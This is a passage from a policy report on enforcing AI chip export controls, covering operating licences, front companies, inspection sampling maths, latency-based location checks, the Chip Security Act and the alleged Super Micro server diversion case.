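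The company looks like a model customer to the authority. Petrie's defence against stockpiling requires each chip to prove that it has used up its old licences. The company's chips pass this check because they really have used them, which makes the company look even more compliant. Petrie also suggests that the application form could ask for the chips' location and purpose, but the seller fills in the form and could give false answers.

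The data centre itself is harder to fake. At 700 watts each, 10,000 chips draw seven megawatts before cooling, so a small electricity bill would suggest that a company is not running the chips it claims to run. An inspector who visited would find empty racks. Once the authority knows, it can stop signing renewals, and every chip will halt within a month. It could not do this under an activation scheme.

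How much this is worth depends on how likely the authority is to find out. Say that a chip has five useful years and that the authority has a 3% chance each month of discovering the sale. With activation, the Shenzhen firm gets all 60 months whatever the authority discovers. With renewal, it gets on average about

(1 − 0.97⁶⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 28 months,

plus whatever is left on the last licence. If the chance of discovery doubles to 6% a month, the average falls to about 16 months. Switching from monthly to weekly licences, by comparison, saves about three weeks at most. An authority with money to spend should therefore probably spend it on finding diverted chips before it spends it on shortening licences. If it never finds any, the Shenzhen firm gets its 60 months under either scheme.

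Renewal makes the purchase riskier even if nobody is investigating it. The Shenzhen firm has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for machines that will stop working if the seller goes bankrupt, gets caught for something else or withholds renewal to get more money. It would presumably pay less for them than for chips that don't need renewal.

Renewal also closes a loophole in record-keeping. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that owners might declare chips defunct and quietly resell them, and recommends that officials verify the disposal, as they do with chemical and nuclear materials. Under an activation scheme, an owner could explain the missing chips by falsely reporting them as broken. Under renewal, the authority stops issuing licences for chips reported as broken, so the owner can't keep them running elsewhere.

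### A front company applies

If the Shenzhen firm cannot find a cloud company willing to cheat, it can set up a front company in Malaysia, with local directors, a lease on a data centre and a plausible plan to sell computing to local businesses. The authority sees a new but respectable applicant. Every document the company submits may be genuine except its statement of whom it is working for, and it repeats that false statement at each renewal.

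In the more thorough check that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the exporter would collect the names of the company's directors, major shareholders and ultimate owners, along with the address of the data centre and the intended use of the chips. It would compare the names with the government's blacklists and use a commercial service to trace hidden ownership through company filings. They rate this as moderately effective, because a service with incomplete or outdated records can miss a carefully built chain of companies. They are more doubtful about checking whether an order suits the customer's line of business, since a sophisticated buyer can create or acquire a company whose business would explain the order. An acquisition seems especially hard to detect, because the company already has years of genuine accounts.

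Exemptions for small buyers make evasion easier. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published on rebuilding.tech, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, criticised an exemption in the now-rescinded diffusion rule that let each firm in many countries receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Six shell companies could have collected 10,000 chips. Burga wanted to lower the limit to 200 for chips without extra security features, in countries where diversion seemed likely. Collecting 10,000 chips would then have required 50 companies. At a few thousand dollars each, the companies would still have cost almost nothing compared with $250 million of chips, though 50 new firms that all suddenly want AI chips are easier to notice than six. Any licensing scheme that excused small owners from scrutiny would have the same problem.

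Most signs that a company is a front are outside its application. One is the source of its money, since a firm with three employees rarely has $250 million. CNAS suggested requiring exporters of large orders to visit the final user's facilities before or after shipping, which would at least force a front company to build something that looks like a working business.

Renewal gives the authority more than one chance to notice a problem. Under an activation scheme, a company could change owners after passing the check, and nothing would prompt the authority to look again. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes renewal as a periodic check-in that the authority would normally approve automatically but could refuse if a chip moved to a prohibited country or turned out to be linked to a barred user. If nobody finds that link, automatic approval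 repeats the mistake made in the original approval.

### The chips stay in Kuala Lumpur

The simplest option for the Shenzhen firm is to rent the cluster and use it over the internet, so that nothing has to be shipped. The authority correctly sees 10,000 chips in the right building, with the right owner and up-to-date licences.

The cloud company may not know about the evasion. If its customer is a front company registered in Singapore, the cloud company can apply for every licence in good faith. The November 2026 rule brought large-scale rental to Chinese companies under export controls, but a seller violates the rule only if it knows where the computing will go.

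To find out, the authority would have to look at the cloud company's customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that add up how much computing each customer has received, using billing records and the logs that show who had which chips. The sum is

computing = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips.

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the customer rents all 10,000 chips for 90 days and achieves 40% of that speed, it gets about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. A customer renting that many chips would stand out in an audit.

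A careful customer would spread its work over several cloud companies so that no single one sees the total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want the companies to share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. The audit would still show only how much computing a customer bought, not who controls the customer. The exporter leaves this same front-company problem to a cloud company that may have thousands of customers.

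Renewal helps a little here, because once the authority has identified the tenant, it can threaten to withhold licences until the cloud company ends the contract. With activation, it could only threaten a fine or a ban on future sales.

### Short licences and honest owners

O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much computing each licence should allow, noting that frequent renewals have both benefits and drawbacks. For the cluster in Kuala Lumpur, monthly renewal means 120,000 licences a year, and daily renewal means 3.65 million. Officials won't read that many applications, so software would have to approve nearly all of them. That seems fine as long as someone also reviews the owner periodically, perhaps twice a year. Without that review, renewal adds little to activation except more paperwork.

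Outages are a bigger worry. If the authority's computers fail for three days and the chips' licences expire at evenly spaced times, about 1,000 of the 10,000 chips stop with monthly licences, about 4,300 with weekly licences, and all of them with daily licences. Losing even 1,000 could be very disruptive, because a large training run uses many chips in step and may have to pause while its operators rearrange the work.

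The obvious remedy is to let owners keep spare licences, and Petrie suggests that a chip should ideally be able to store several. But each spare also gives a diverted chip one more period of use after the authority stops signing licences. A chip with a weekly licence and three spares can survive an outage of up to three weeks, and it will run for at most four weeks after the authority cuts it off. A monthly licence without spares gives a diverted chip about as much time but doesn't give an honest owner the same protection against outages.

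In theory, short licences with a few spares are better than long ones. But the authority would have to tolerate a small stockpile of spare licences, and existing chips may not have enough eFuses to record weekly licences.

### How many chips to inspect

Since so much depends on discovery, it matters how many chips an inspector has to check. If a share *f* of the chips is missing, a chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − *f*. If the inspector picks *k* of them, all are present with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore

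1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Missing from the cluster | 60 checks | 300 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (500 chips) | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% (100 chips) | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% (10 chips) | 6% | 26% |

Checking 60 chips is enough to catch a company that has sold 5% of its chips. That many checks would probably miss a company that has sold only 1%, but checking another 60 every quarter would give a 91% chance of catching it over the year. The size of the cluster hardly affects these odds, even at a million chips.

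CNAS used the same formula in reverse to design a worldwide programme. It asked how many checks would give 90% confidence of noticing if 10,000 chips had gone missing from a stock of one million. The answer is

ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 229.

Doing this twice a year takes about 460 checks, which CNAS rounded up to one chip in every 2,000. For comparison, BIS made about 1,000 checks on users of all kinds of controlled goods in 2021. The number of checks would have to grow with the stock of chips, to about 5,000 a year for ten million chips.

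At that rate, inspectors would check about five of the chips in Kuala Lumpur each year. They would have a roughly 92% chance of noticing within six months if the company had sold all 10,000, but only a 22% chance of noticing within a year if it had sold 500. CNAS accepted the lower odds for small sales because it wanted to detect smuggling on the scale of a large AI cluster, and thought that a few hundred smuggled chips mattered much less.

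That reasoning is weaker if the chips come from many companies. A buyer in Shenzhen could collect 500 chips from each of 20 companies. Inspectors would probably still catch at least one company, since 10,000 chips would be missing in all, but each company caught would expose only 500 chips. The authority could stop renewing those, but the other 9,500 would keep running unless the investigation led to them. Checking risky owners far more often than trusted ones would make sense, as CNAS also recommended.

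Extra checks would cost little. CNAS put the fixed costs of a programme with staff in 30 offices at nearly $11 million a year, and each inspection at about $200. Sixty extra checks on the Kuala Lumpur cluster would cost about $12,000, to protect $250 million of hardware. The checks also wouldn't disturb honest owners much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would already have about 45 replacements a year.

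The formula assumes that the owner cannot choose the sample or prepare for it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice, random timing and random samples of identified chips. CNAS's cheapest version would have owners post the selected chips to a nearby US government office, and Avellar and Grunewald would allow 24 to 48 hours. Both papers assume that owners would not have time to fetch a chip from China without attracting attention. This may be optimistic, since Shenzhen is about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur. An unannounced visit would be safer.

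Cameras could monitor the racks between visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner might now replace a live video feed with an AI-generated one. To check for this, they propose that the inspector ask staff on camera to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code.

### A box with the right label

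The company in Kuala Lumpur could fool an inspector who only counts servers by filling its racks with broken ones and copying the originals' serial numbers onto them. Prosecutors allege that smugglers did this with servers from Super Micro.

The arithmetic shows how badly this damages an inspection. Let *d* be the chance that the inspector recognises a substitute when looking at one. The chance of finding at least one becomes

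1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)^*k*.

If 5% of the chips are substitutes and the inspector recognises one in ten of them, checking 60 chips finds a substitute only 26% of the time, compared with 95% if the inspector recognised every one. If the substitutes are so good that the inspector can't recognise any (*d* is zero), a larger sample doesn't help, because even checking all 10,000 chips would find nothing.

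A better test is to switch on each sampled chip and have it answer a fresh challenge with its device key. A dummy has no key, and a cheaper chip with a false label has the wrong one, so *d* rises to nearly one and the original formula applies again. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking labels first and then using the device key to confirm, because the key check takes more time and effort.

The chips in a working data centre are already running, so a computer could challenge all 10,000 over the network, but the answers might come from chips elsewhere. To confirm that an answer comes from the machine in front of them, the inspector has to disconnect that machine from everything else before sending the challenge. This is slow, so a random sample is still useful. The test also fails if someone has extracted a device key and loaded it into another chip, which is why Scher and Thiergart regard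 protecting that key as the main security problem for remote location checks too.

A sampled chip may also be absent for an innocent reason, such as a repair. The inspector can ask to see the faulty chip or proof of its disposal, and can check whether the owner reports more failures than usual. If the owner of 10,000 chips says that 500 broke this year, when 45 would be normal, the inspector has reason to investigate.

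Even a perfect inspection only confirms that the chips are where their owner says they are. It would expose both kinds of resale, and a front company that had sent its chips abroad. A front company that kept its chips in Malaysia but used them for a client in Shenzhen would pass, as would a cloud company that rented them out. Nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the inspectors' failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s partly to a heavy reliance on inspecting particular facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded by considering a wider range of information about each country. For chips, that would mean examining payments, ownership and customers as well as the chips themselves.

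### What happened with stolen phones

The best-known locks that make diverted hardware useless are those on phones. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which prevents anyone from reactivating a lost or stolen iPhone without the owner's account details. At first, owners had to switch it on themselves.

In February 2015, officials in New York, San Francisco and London credited such "kill switches" with a sharp fall in theft. *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* reports that robberies of iPhones fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco between January 2013 and December 2014. Robberies of all phones fell by 16% in New York and 27% in San Francisco. In London, reports of smartphones stolen from people fell by 40% in a year, according to *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015).

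The lock probably explains only part of the fall in phone crime. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* noted that robberies and thefts of every kind fell by 22% in San Francisco between 2013 and 2014, so phone crime as a whole fell only slightly more than other crime. Thefts of iPhones fell much more, but some thieves had switched to other phones. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported that early figures released that year showed a rise in thefts of Samsung products, and that New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, concluded that criminals had learned to look for phones without a kill switch. Rohlf pointed out that chip smugglers could likewise look for chips without a lock.

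The improvement did not last in London. Police there recorded 3,311 phone thefts and robberies in August 2022. In 2024, when kill switches had been around for a decade, they recorded 81,439, or almost 6,800 a month on average, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026).

Thieves found several ways to make money from phones with locks. Some snatched phones while people were using them, when they were already unlocked. Middlemen broke phones up for parts or unlocked them, and gangs smuggled others out of the country. The Metropolitan Police also report that as phone security has improved, criminals have increasingly targeted the owners, posing as a trusted organisation to get their passwords and sometimes using threats.

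Thefts have since fallen, to 71,867 in 2025 and to 39,793 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 49,136 in the same months of 2025. Apple strengthened its security worldwide in 2026 and has been sharing data with the police, including whether stolen phones reconnect to a network. The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026) reported an 18% fall in iPhone thefts in a year, which the police attributed in significant part to this partnership. It is hard to tell how much the lock contributed, because total thefts were already falling in 2025, before Apple's changes, and the police were also arresting large numbers of thieves, more than 700 in September 2026 alone.

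This record is fairly encouraging for efforts to combat AI chip theft. A cloud company that lost a truckload of chips would report it at once, and the authority would refuse to activate the chips or renew their licences. To use them, the thieves would have to deceive or threaten someone at the company, much as phone thieves do.

An owner who diverts chips is more like a person selling a used phone than a person whose phone has been stolen. A theft victim wants the lock to hold, and will report the theft and try to keep the password secret. A complicit reseller reports nothing and submits the renewal requests every month, because the buyer is paying for that. Similarly, someone selling a phone turns off Activation Lock before handing it over, and Apple has no reason to object, since it did not design the lock to control whom an owner sells to.

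## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A complicit cloud company can renew licences for chips it has sold to buyers in Shenzhen because an operating licence works wherever the chip is. This would fail if the authority knew each chip's location every day. Location verification aims to locate chips remotely, usually by timing how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server.

### Timing the answer

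The server sends the chip a fresh challenge, as for an attestation, and records how long the signed answer takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go out and come back. So if the answer arrives after *t* milliseconds,

distance ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres.

A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is within about 500 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, however good its connection. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from Singapore, could in theory reply in 3.1 milliseconds.

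Real answers take longer because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Suppose the answer from Kuala Lumpur takes 10 milliseconds. That would show only that the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore, a circle that also includes Jakarta and Phuket. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the check rules out China, although it can't show that the chip is in Malaysia rather than Indonesia. Servers in other cities would narrow down the location, because the chip must be inside every server's circle.

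A cautious authority would assume a faster signal, about 300 km per millisecond, because radio and laser links through air or space can carry messages at that speed. Someone with a very good link could in principle get an answer from Shenzhen to Singapore in about 17 milliseconds instead of 26. Even at that speed, a 10-millisecond answer puts the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which excludes China.

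Location checks are harder near China's border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need an answer within 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves the chip very little time to sign it. In *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of a bill to require such checks, the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts their accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). By the same formula, that allows 0.8 milliseconds for both the signal's round trip and the signature. This would require a server close to each data centre, and either a very quick signature or a reliable allowance for the time signing takes. A much less precise check would be enough for chips in Malaysia or Singapore, which are farther from China.

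A fast answer rules out distant locations, but one that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested network. The server can ask again, and one fast answer is enough because a distant chip can't answer quickly. If congestion independently delays half of a nearby chip's answers, ten in a row will be slow only about once in a thousand times. If an owner's chips never answer quickly, someone has to find out whether the connection is bad or the owner is hiding something.

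### What it would take to cheat

The cloud company might leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur that passes each challenge to the chips in Shenzhen and sends back their answers. This would not help, because the detour adds about 25 milliseconds by fibre, and nearly 17 even by the fastest radio or laser link. The small computer can't answer the challenges itself without the device key.

The location check therefore depends on the device key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted the keys from 10,000 chips, one ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer the checks for all of them. Each chip has a different key, so a physical attack would have to succeed on all 10,000 chips. Rohlf wanted a lock to have this same property. A firmware flaw that exposed every chip's key would be much worse.

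The signature also has to come from the AI chip itself. If the server machine's ordinary processor or network card signs the answer, the check locates that part, and the owner can ship the AI chips without it. The authority also has to trust the servers it uses to send the challenges, usually called landmark servers. Someone who took one over could record false times, which is a good reason to use several, run by different organisations.

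The easiest way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chips so that they don't respond. Some honest owners will also keep their data centres off the internet, for security. The value of a location check therefore depends heavily on what happens when a chip doesn't respond.

### Satellites, software and inspectors

Other methods have different weaknesses.

| Method | What the authority must trust | What it can miss |
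| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time | The device key and the landmark servers | Chips kept offline; small distances across a border |
| Satellite positioning | That the receiver is beside the chip and the signals are genuine | Chips moved away from their receiver; false signals |
| Location data reported by software | The owner's software and network | An owner who edits the data or disguises the connection |
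| On-site audits | The inspector, and a way to tell real chips from dummies | Anything that happens between visits |

Chip owners could falsify a location check based on satellite positioning, the method phones use. Satellite signals are faint, and a data centre is a large metal and concrete building, so the receiver would probably need an antenna on the roof. The owner could leave the antenna there after moving the chips, or feed the receiver imitation signals. Data that software reports, such as a machine's internet address, costs less to collect and is about as easy to falsify.

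Audits are the only one of these methods that works for an isolated data centre, but they are also the slowest. Timing checks and audits work well together, because a server can challenge all 10,000 chips in Kuala Lumpur every day at almost no cost, and inspectors can then concentrate on the ones that don't respond. At the failure rate of the American supercomputer in the previous section, about 45 chips a year would break and stop responding, so it would be worth sending an inspector if 500 stopped responding in the same month.

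None of the methods would notice a barred user renting chips that are in exactly the right building.

### What Nvidia can already do

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that customers install to monitor how their chips perform across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip is in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A year later, Huang's written statement to the Senate presented Fleet Intelligence as a technology for detecting smuggling.

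Optional location software won't catch a smuggler's customers, who can choose not to install it. It could still help honest companies show that they have kept their chips. If Nvidia required it for sales in countries where diversion is common, missing reports would be a warning sign. The reports' reliability would depend on whether the chip signs them and whether Nvidia measures how long the answers take.

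Nvidia seems to think a mandatory system is possible. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said so in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put anything in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

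Foster cosponsors the bill that would require tracking, so this account of a private conversation comes from one interested party, but it is easy to believe. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and reports that working prototypes exist on H100s. Reuters reported in 2025 that independent technical experts agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available, with much of it already in Nvidia's chips.

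Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres and guard against theft and other security breaches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* attributes this to two sources who spoke to Reuters. This is good evidence that tracking is practical on a large scale, but because Alphabet wants the check to work, it doesn't show how well tracking would work against an owner who wanted to defeat it.

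### Half of Foster's plan

In 2025, Foster told Reuters that the planned legislation would have regulators write rules for tracking chips after export and for preventing chips from starting if they were not properly licensed. The second set of rules would have been something like the activation certificates or operating licences described in earlier sections.

The Chip Security Act kept mainly the first. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it with Foster and others in May 2025. A draft from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which would restrict a chip to a permitted area. It also does not direct the department to require special hardware for location checks.

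The difference matters once the chips have reached Shenzhen. In the example from the previous section, a buyer of diverted chips with monthly licences got about 28 months of use on average, because the authority was slow to discover the sale. Suppose that location checks exposed the sale on the first day. With operating licences, the authority would stop renewing them and the buyer would get at most one month of use. With location checks alone, the buyer would still get all 60 months, even though the authority knew about the sale.

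Early discovery would also let BIS stop the next shipment, fine the seller and investigate its other customers while the evidence was recent. Losing the supplier after the first delivery would be a serious setback for a smuggling network that expects to make many, but it would not affect a front company that needed only one.

### What the committee passed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The bill mainly requires exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them to a destination of concern. This requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and covers only techniques that are feasible at the time.

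The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and one is enough. The July 2025 draft sets out the options in most detail:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has approval to use the chips;
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, that it can account for every chip;
- timing checks from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
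- other methods that Commerce decides can establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

The certification option is open only to a company that keeps continuous and secure control of the chips and shows Commerce that it does. An American cloud company could use it for a data centre it ran in Malaysia, but the Malaysian company in the running example could not, so it would need audits, timing checks or some other approved method.

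These options differ greatly in what they would catch. A daily timing check would show within a day or two that a chip had stopped responding from Kuala Lumpur, while an annual audit might come eleven months after the chip had left. Congress would be letting Commerce Department officials determine most of the bill's effect.

The committee's version changed what triggers a report, as well as the deadline. Under the July 2025 draft, a company with an export licence or other authorisation had to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. A company without such information had nothing to report, which gave it some reason not to look. The committee's version, quoted by Rehman, requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern, after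 a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A company would therefore have to report a chip that stopped responding and could not be checked in that time. This would close much of the gap that disconnected chips leave in a timing check, although BIS would still have to follow up the reports.

Investigating chips that stop responding may be the weak point. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, expects the bill to create work at BIS for the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That work covers writing the rules, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports for Congress. If a million chips abroad broke down at the supercomputer's rate, about 4,500 a year would permanently stop responding for innocent reasons. Ten people could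 not investigate them all, so they would have to look for clusters of missing chips and leave most isolated cases to the exporters.

The bill also allows Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks this should be compulsory, partly because the record could later help to verify a treaty. It would be useful much sooner for comparing reports from different companies. An official may attribute one company's report of 20 silent chips to ordinary breakdowns, but would have reason to suspect smuggling if similar reports came from 25 companies that share a director.

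### Into the defence bill

Supporters then attached the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a version as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which begins with an assessment of which mechanisms could provide reliable verification. By mid-July the measure was also due to enter the Senate's defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks's website.

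The final text of the US defense bill, released on 8 December 2026, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, and *US defense bill proposes new AI chip export curbs on China* (The News International, 2026) describes the requirements as location-tracking rules. The House had not voted on the bill as of 9 December, so the requirements were not law.

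The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act but may not include all of it, and the March deadlines and reporting duty may have changed in negotiation. A related measure in the bill, on chipmaking equipment, is softer than the original, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom Shepardson and Freifeld quote.

The defence bill would also make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. This would address rentals by barred customers, which location checks cannot detect when the chip is where it should be.

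### Backdoors and kill switches

The most heated dispute has been over whether tracking would make the chips less secure. In August 2025 Nvidia promised no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products. A backdoor is a way into a device that its owner doesn't know about, and a kill switch lets someone else turn the device off. Nvidia argued that either would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit.

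The argument is strong against operating licences, because they exist to let someone other than the owner stop the chip. They give that person the same power whether they are called licences or kill switches. Petrie's precautions against stolen signing keys make the power safer but don't remove it.

That objection has much less force against a timing check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the software would measure only the chip's approximate location. It would not see what the chip was computing and could not slow or stop it. The owner could inspect and control the software, but the check doesn't depend on the owner's obedience. Refusing to answer would trigger a report, and controlling the software wouldn't let the owner produce a fast, correctly signed answer from a distant chip. Under the Action Fund's description, companies would keep the location data to themselves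 unless they had evidence of diversion or tampering to report. The committee's version would send the government somewhat more, since a failed check would be enough to require a report.

The Action Fund overstates the bill's protection when it writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring them. The clause would not remove any power Commerce may have to require them under another law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the earlier Senate bill also directed officials to study ways of modifying how illegally acquired chips function. Buyers can reasonably suspect that tracking might be a first step toward kill switches.

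The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also worries that an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate, or even disable, the most sensitive chips used by American and allied governments, armed forces and businesses. Any added software that answers messages from outside does give attackers another target. The Action Fund replies that a timing check would extend the attestation system that Nvidia's chips already have and large cloud companies already use. If so, the extra risk is probably small, and Commerce could reduce it further by not requiring the check on chips that stay in the United States.

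Some critics compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for law enforcement to read private messages. Security experts objected that criminals and spies could exploit it too, and the government dropped the programme. The comparison fits a chip that secretly gives the government access to its owner's data, but not a published program that reports how long a signal took. An operating licence is between the two, since it keeps the data private but gives an outsider control over the machine.

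On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for sale to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, when the Chip Security Act and two other measures were heading for the defence bill, Beijing denounced the new curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

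The Chinese government wants companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it another reason to discourage purchases of the H20. So the summons is weak evidence that the technology is dangerous, and better evidence that talk of tracking can damage Nvidia's legal sales to China. Such talk would presumably matter less to buyers of smuggled chips, who already accept hardware with no warranty and an uncertain history.

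### Feasibility, cost and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". If Foster's account is right, Nvidia, the association's most important member on this subject, was not saying the same in private. "Untested" is the fairest of these criticisms, because nobody has publicly shown a timing check working across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want to cheat.

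Other trade associations wanted the technology validated at global scale before any mandate. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. A trial in one country would provide evidence before a wider mandate. If Commerce required timing checks for six months on new chips going to Malaysia, it would learn how often honest data centres failed them, how long repairs took and how many reports BIS would have to handle. It could then decide whether to extend the checks.

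The associations also objected that isolated data centres could not respond to a server. The bill largely meets this objection by allowing audits and certifications instead. But to avoid daily checks, a dishonest company could falsely claim that its data centre is isolated. Frequent, unannounced visits to isolated sites would make this claim less attractive.

Good estimates of what these measures would cost the industry are hard to find. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost the private sector less than $214 million a year, the level at which the law treats such a mandate as large. But that estimate covers only companies that don't need a licence and would have to give Commerce information on request. The office left out the cost of the security mechanisms because the law doesn't treat conditions of an export licence as mandates. A software update would presumably cost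 little per chip. Regular audits of every foreign data centre would cost more, and owners would bear much of the cost.

The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. A cloud company in Indonesia might well prefer a chip that doesn't report its location to a foreign company. The Action Fund argues that having no tracking is worse for sales, because a government that can't tell where chips go has to restrict whole regions. The November 2026 rule strengthened that argument by restricting sales to much of Southeast Asia. A buyer facing the rule's paperwork might accept a timing check in exchange for a quicker answer.

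Congress would have to make sure buyers got something in return. The July 2025 draft suggested faster licensing for chips with stronger security mechanisms and called for Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls. It also authorised Commerce to waive the requirements if foreign chips became common enough to undermine them, but only after the department had tried to bring those chips under American rules. Without such concessions, the industry's complaint seems fair, because honest buyers would take on a new obligation while still facing the same restrictions.

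### Four years, and an appointment

Other critics want a tougher bill. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the text closely, objects first that the deadlines are much later in the committee's version than in the original bill.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require a basic security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Require reports of possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
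| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Must do so within two more years | May do so within two more years |

If the March deadlines survived and the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might not be required until December 2027 and stronger ones until December 2030. The four-year wait for stronger checks would cover most of a chip's useful life. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the timetable. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration, but he did not link the feedback to the deadlines.

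Commerce could act before the deadlines, and a timing check that needs only a software update is a good candidate for early action. Stronger hardware would take years whatever Congress wrote. The softer wording of the last step may matter more than any of the dates, because a future administration could finish the assessment, approve of the findings and still require nothing.

The timetable also applies only to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after the rules take effect. A cluster already running in Kuala Lumpur would seem to fall outside the rules until its owner re-exported or transferred it, and an owner who planned to sell it to a buyer in Shenzhen would be unlikely to ask for the security update first. Commerce could reduce this gap by requiring buyers of new chips to update the ones they already own.

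Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". The bill lets Commerce rely on periodic audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, and an owner who knows when the inspector is coming can prepare. The company in Kuala Lumpur could borrow chips for the week or have its diverted ones sent back. The sampling odds in the previous section all assume that it can't. The wording still allows Commerce to make the visits unpredictable, which would be one of the cheapest improvements available, since an unannounced inspection costs about the same as a scheduled one.

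## The Super Micro case: servers resold through a shell buyer

A chip owner can pass an inspection without borrowing chips if the inspector accepts fakes. US prosecutors allege that smugglers staged thousands of fake servers in Southeast Asia to hide that the real ones, built by the Californian company Super Micro, had gone to China. This is the largest known criminal case over diverted AI chips, and it is unusually well documented because prosecutors have released photographs, camera footage and private messages.

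Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the first indictment on 19 March 2026. It charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was a senior vice president and director; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer". On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who allegedly financed some of the purchases.

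### From America to unmarked boxes

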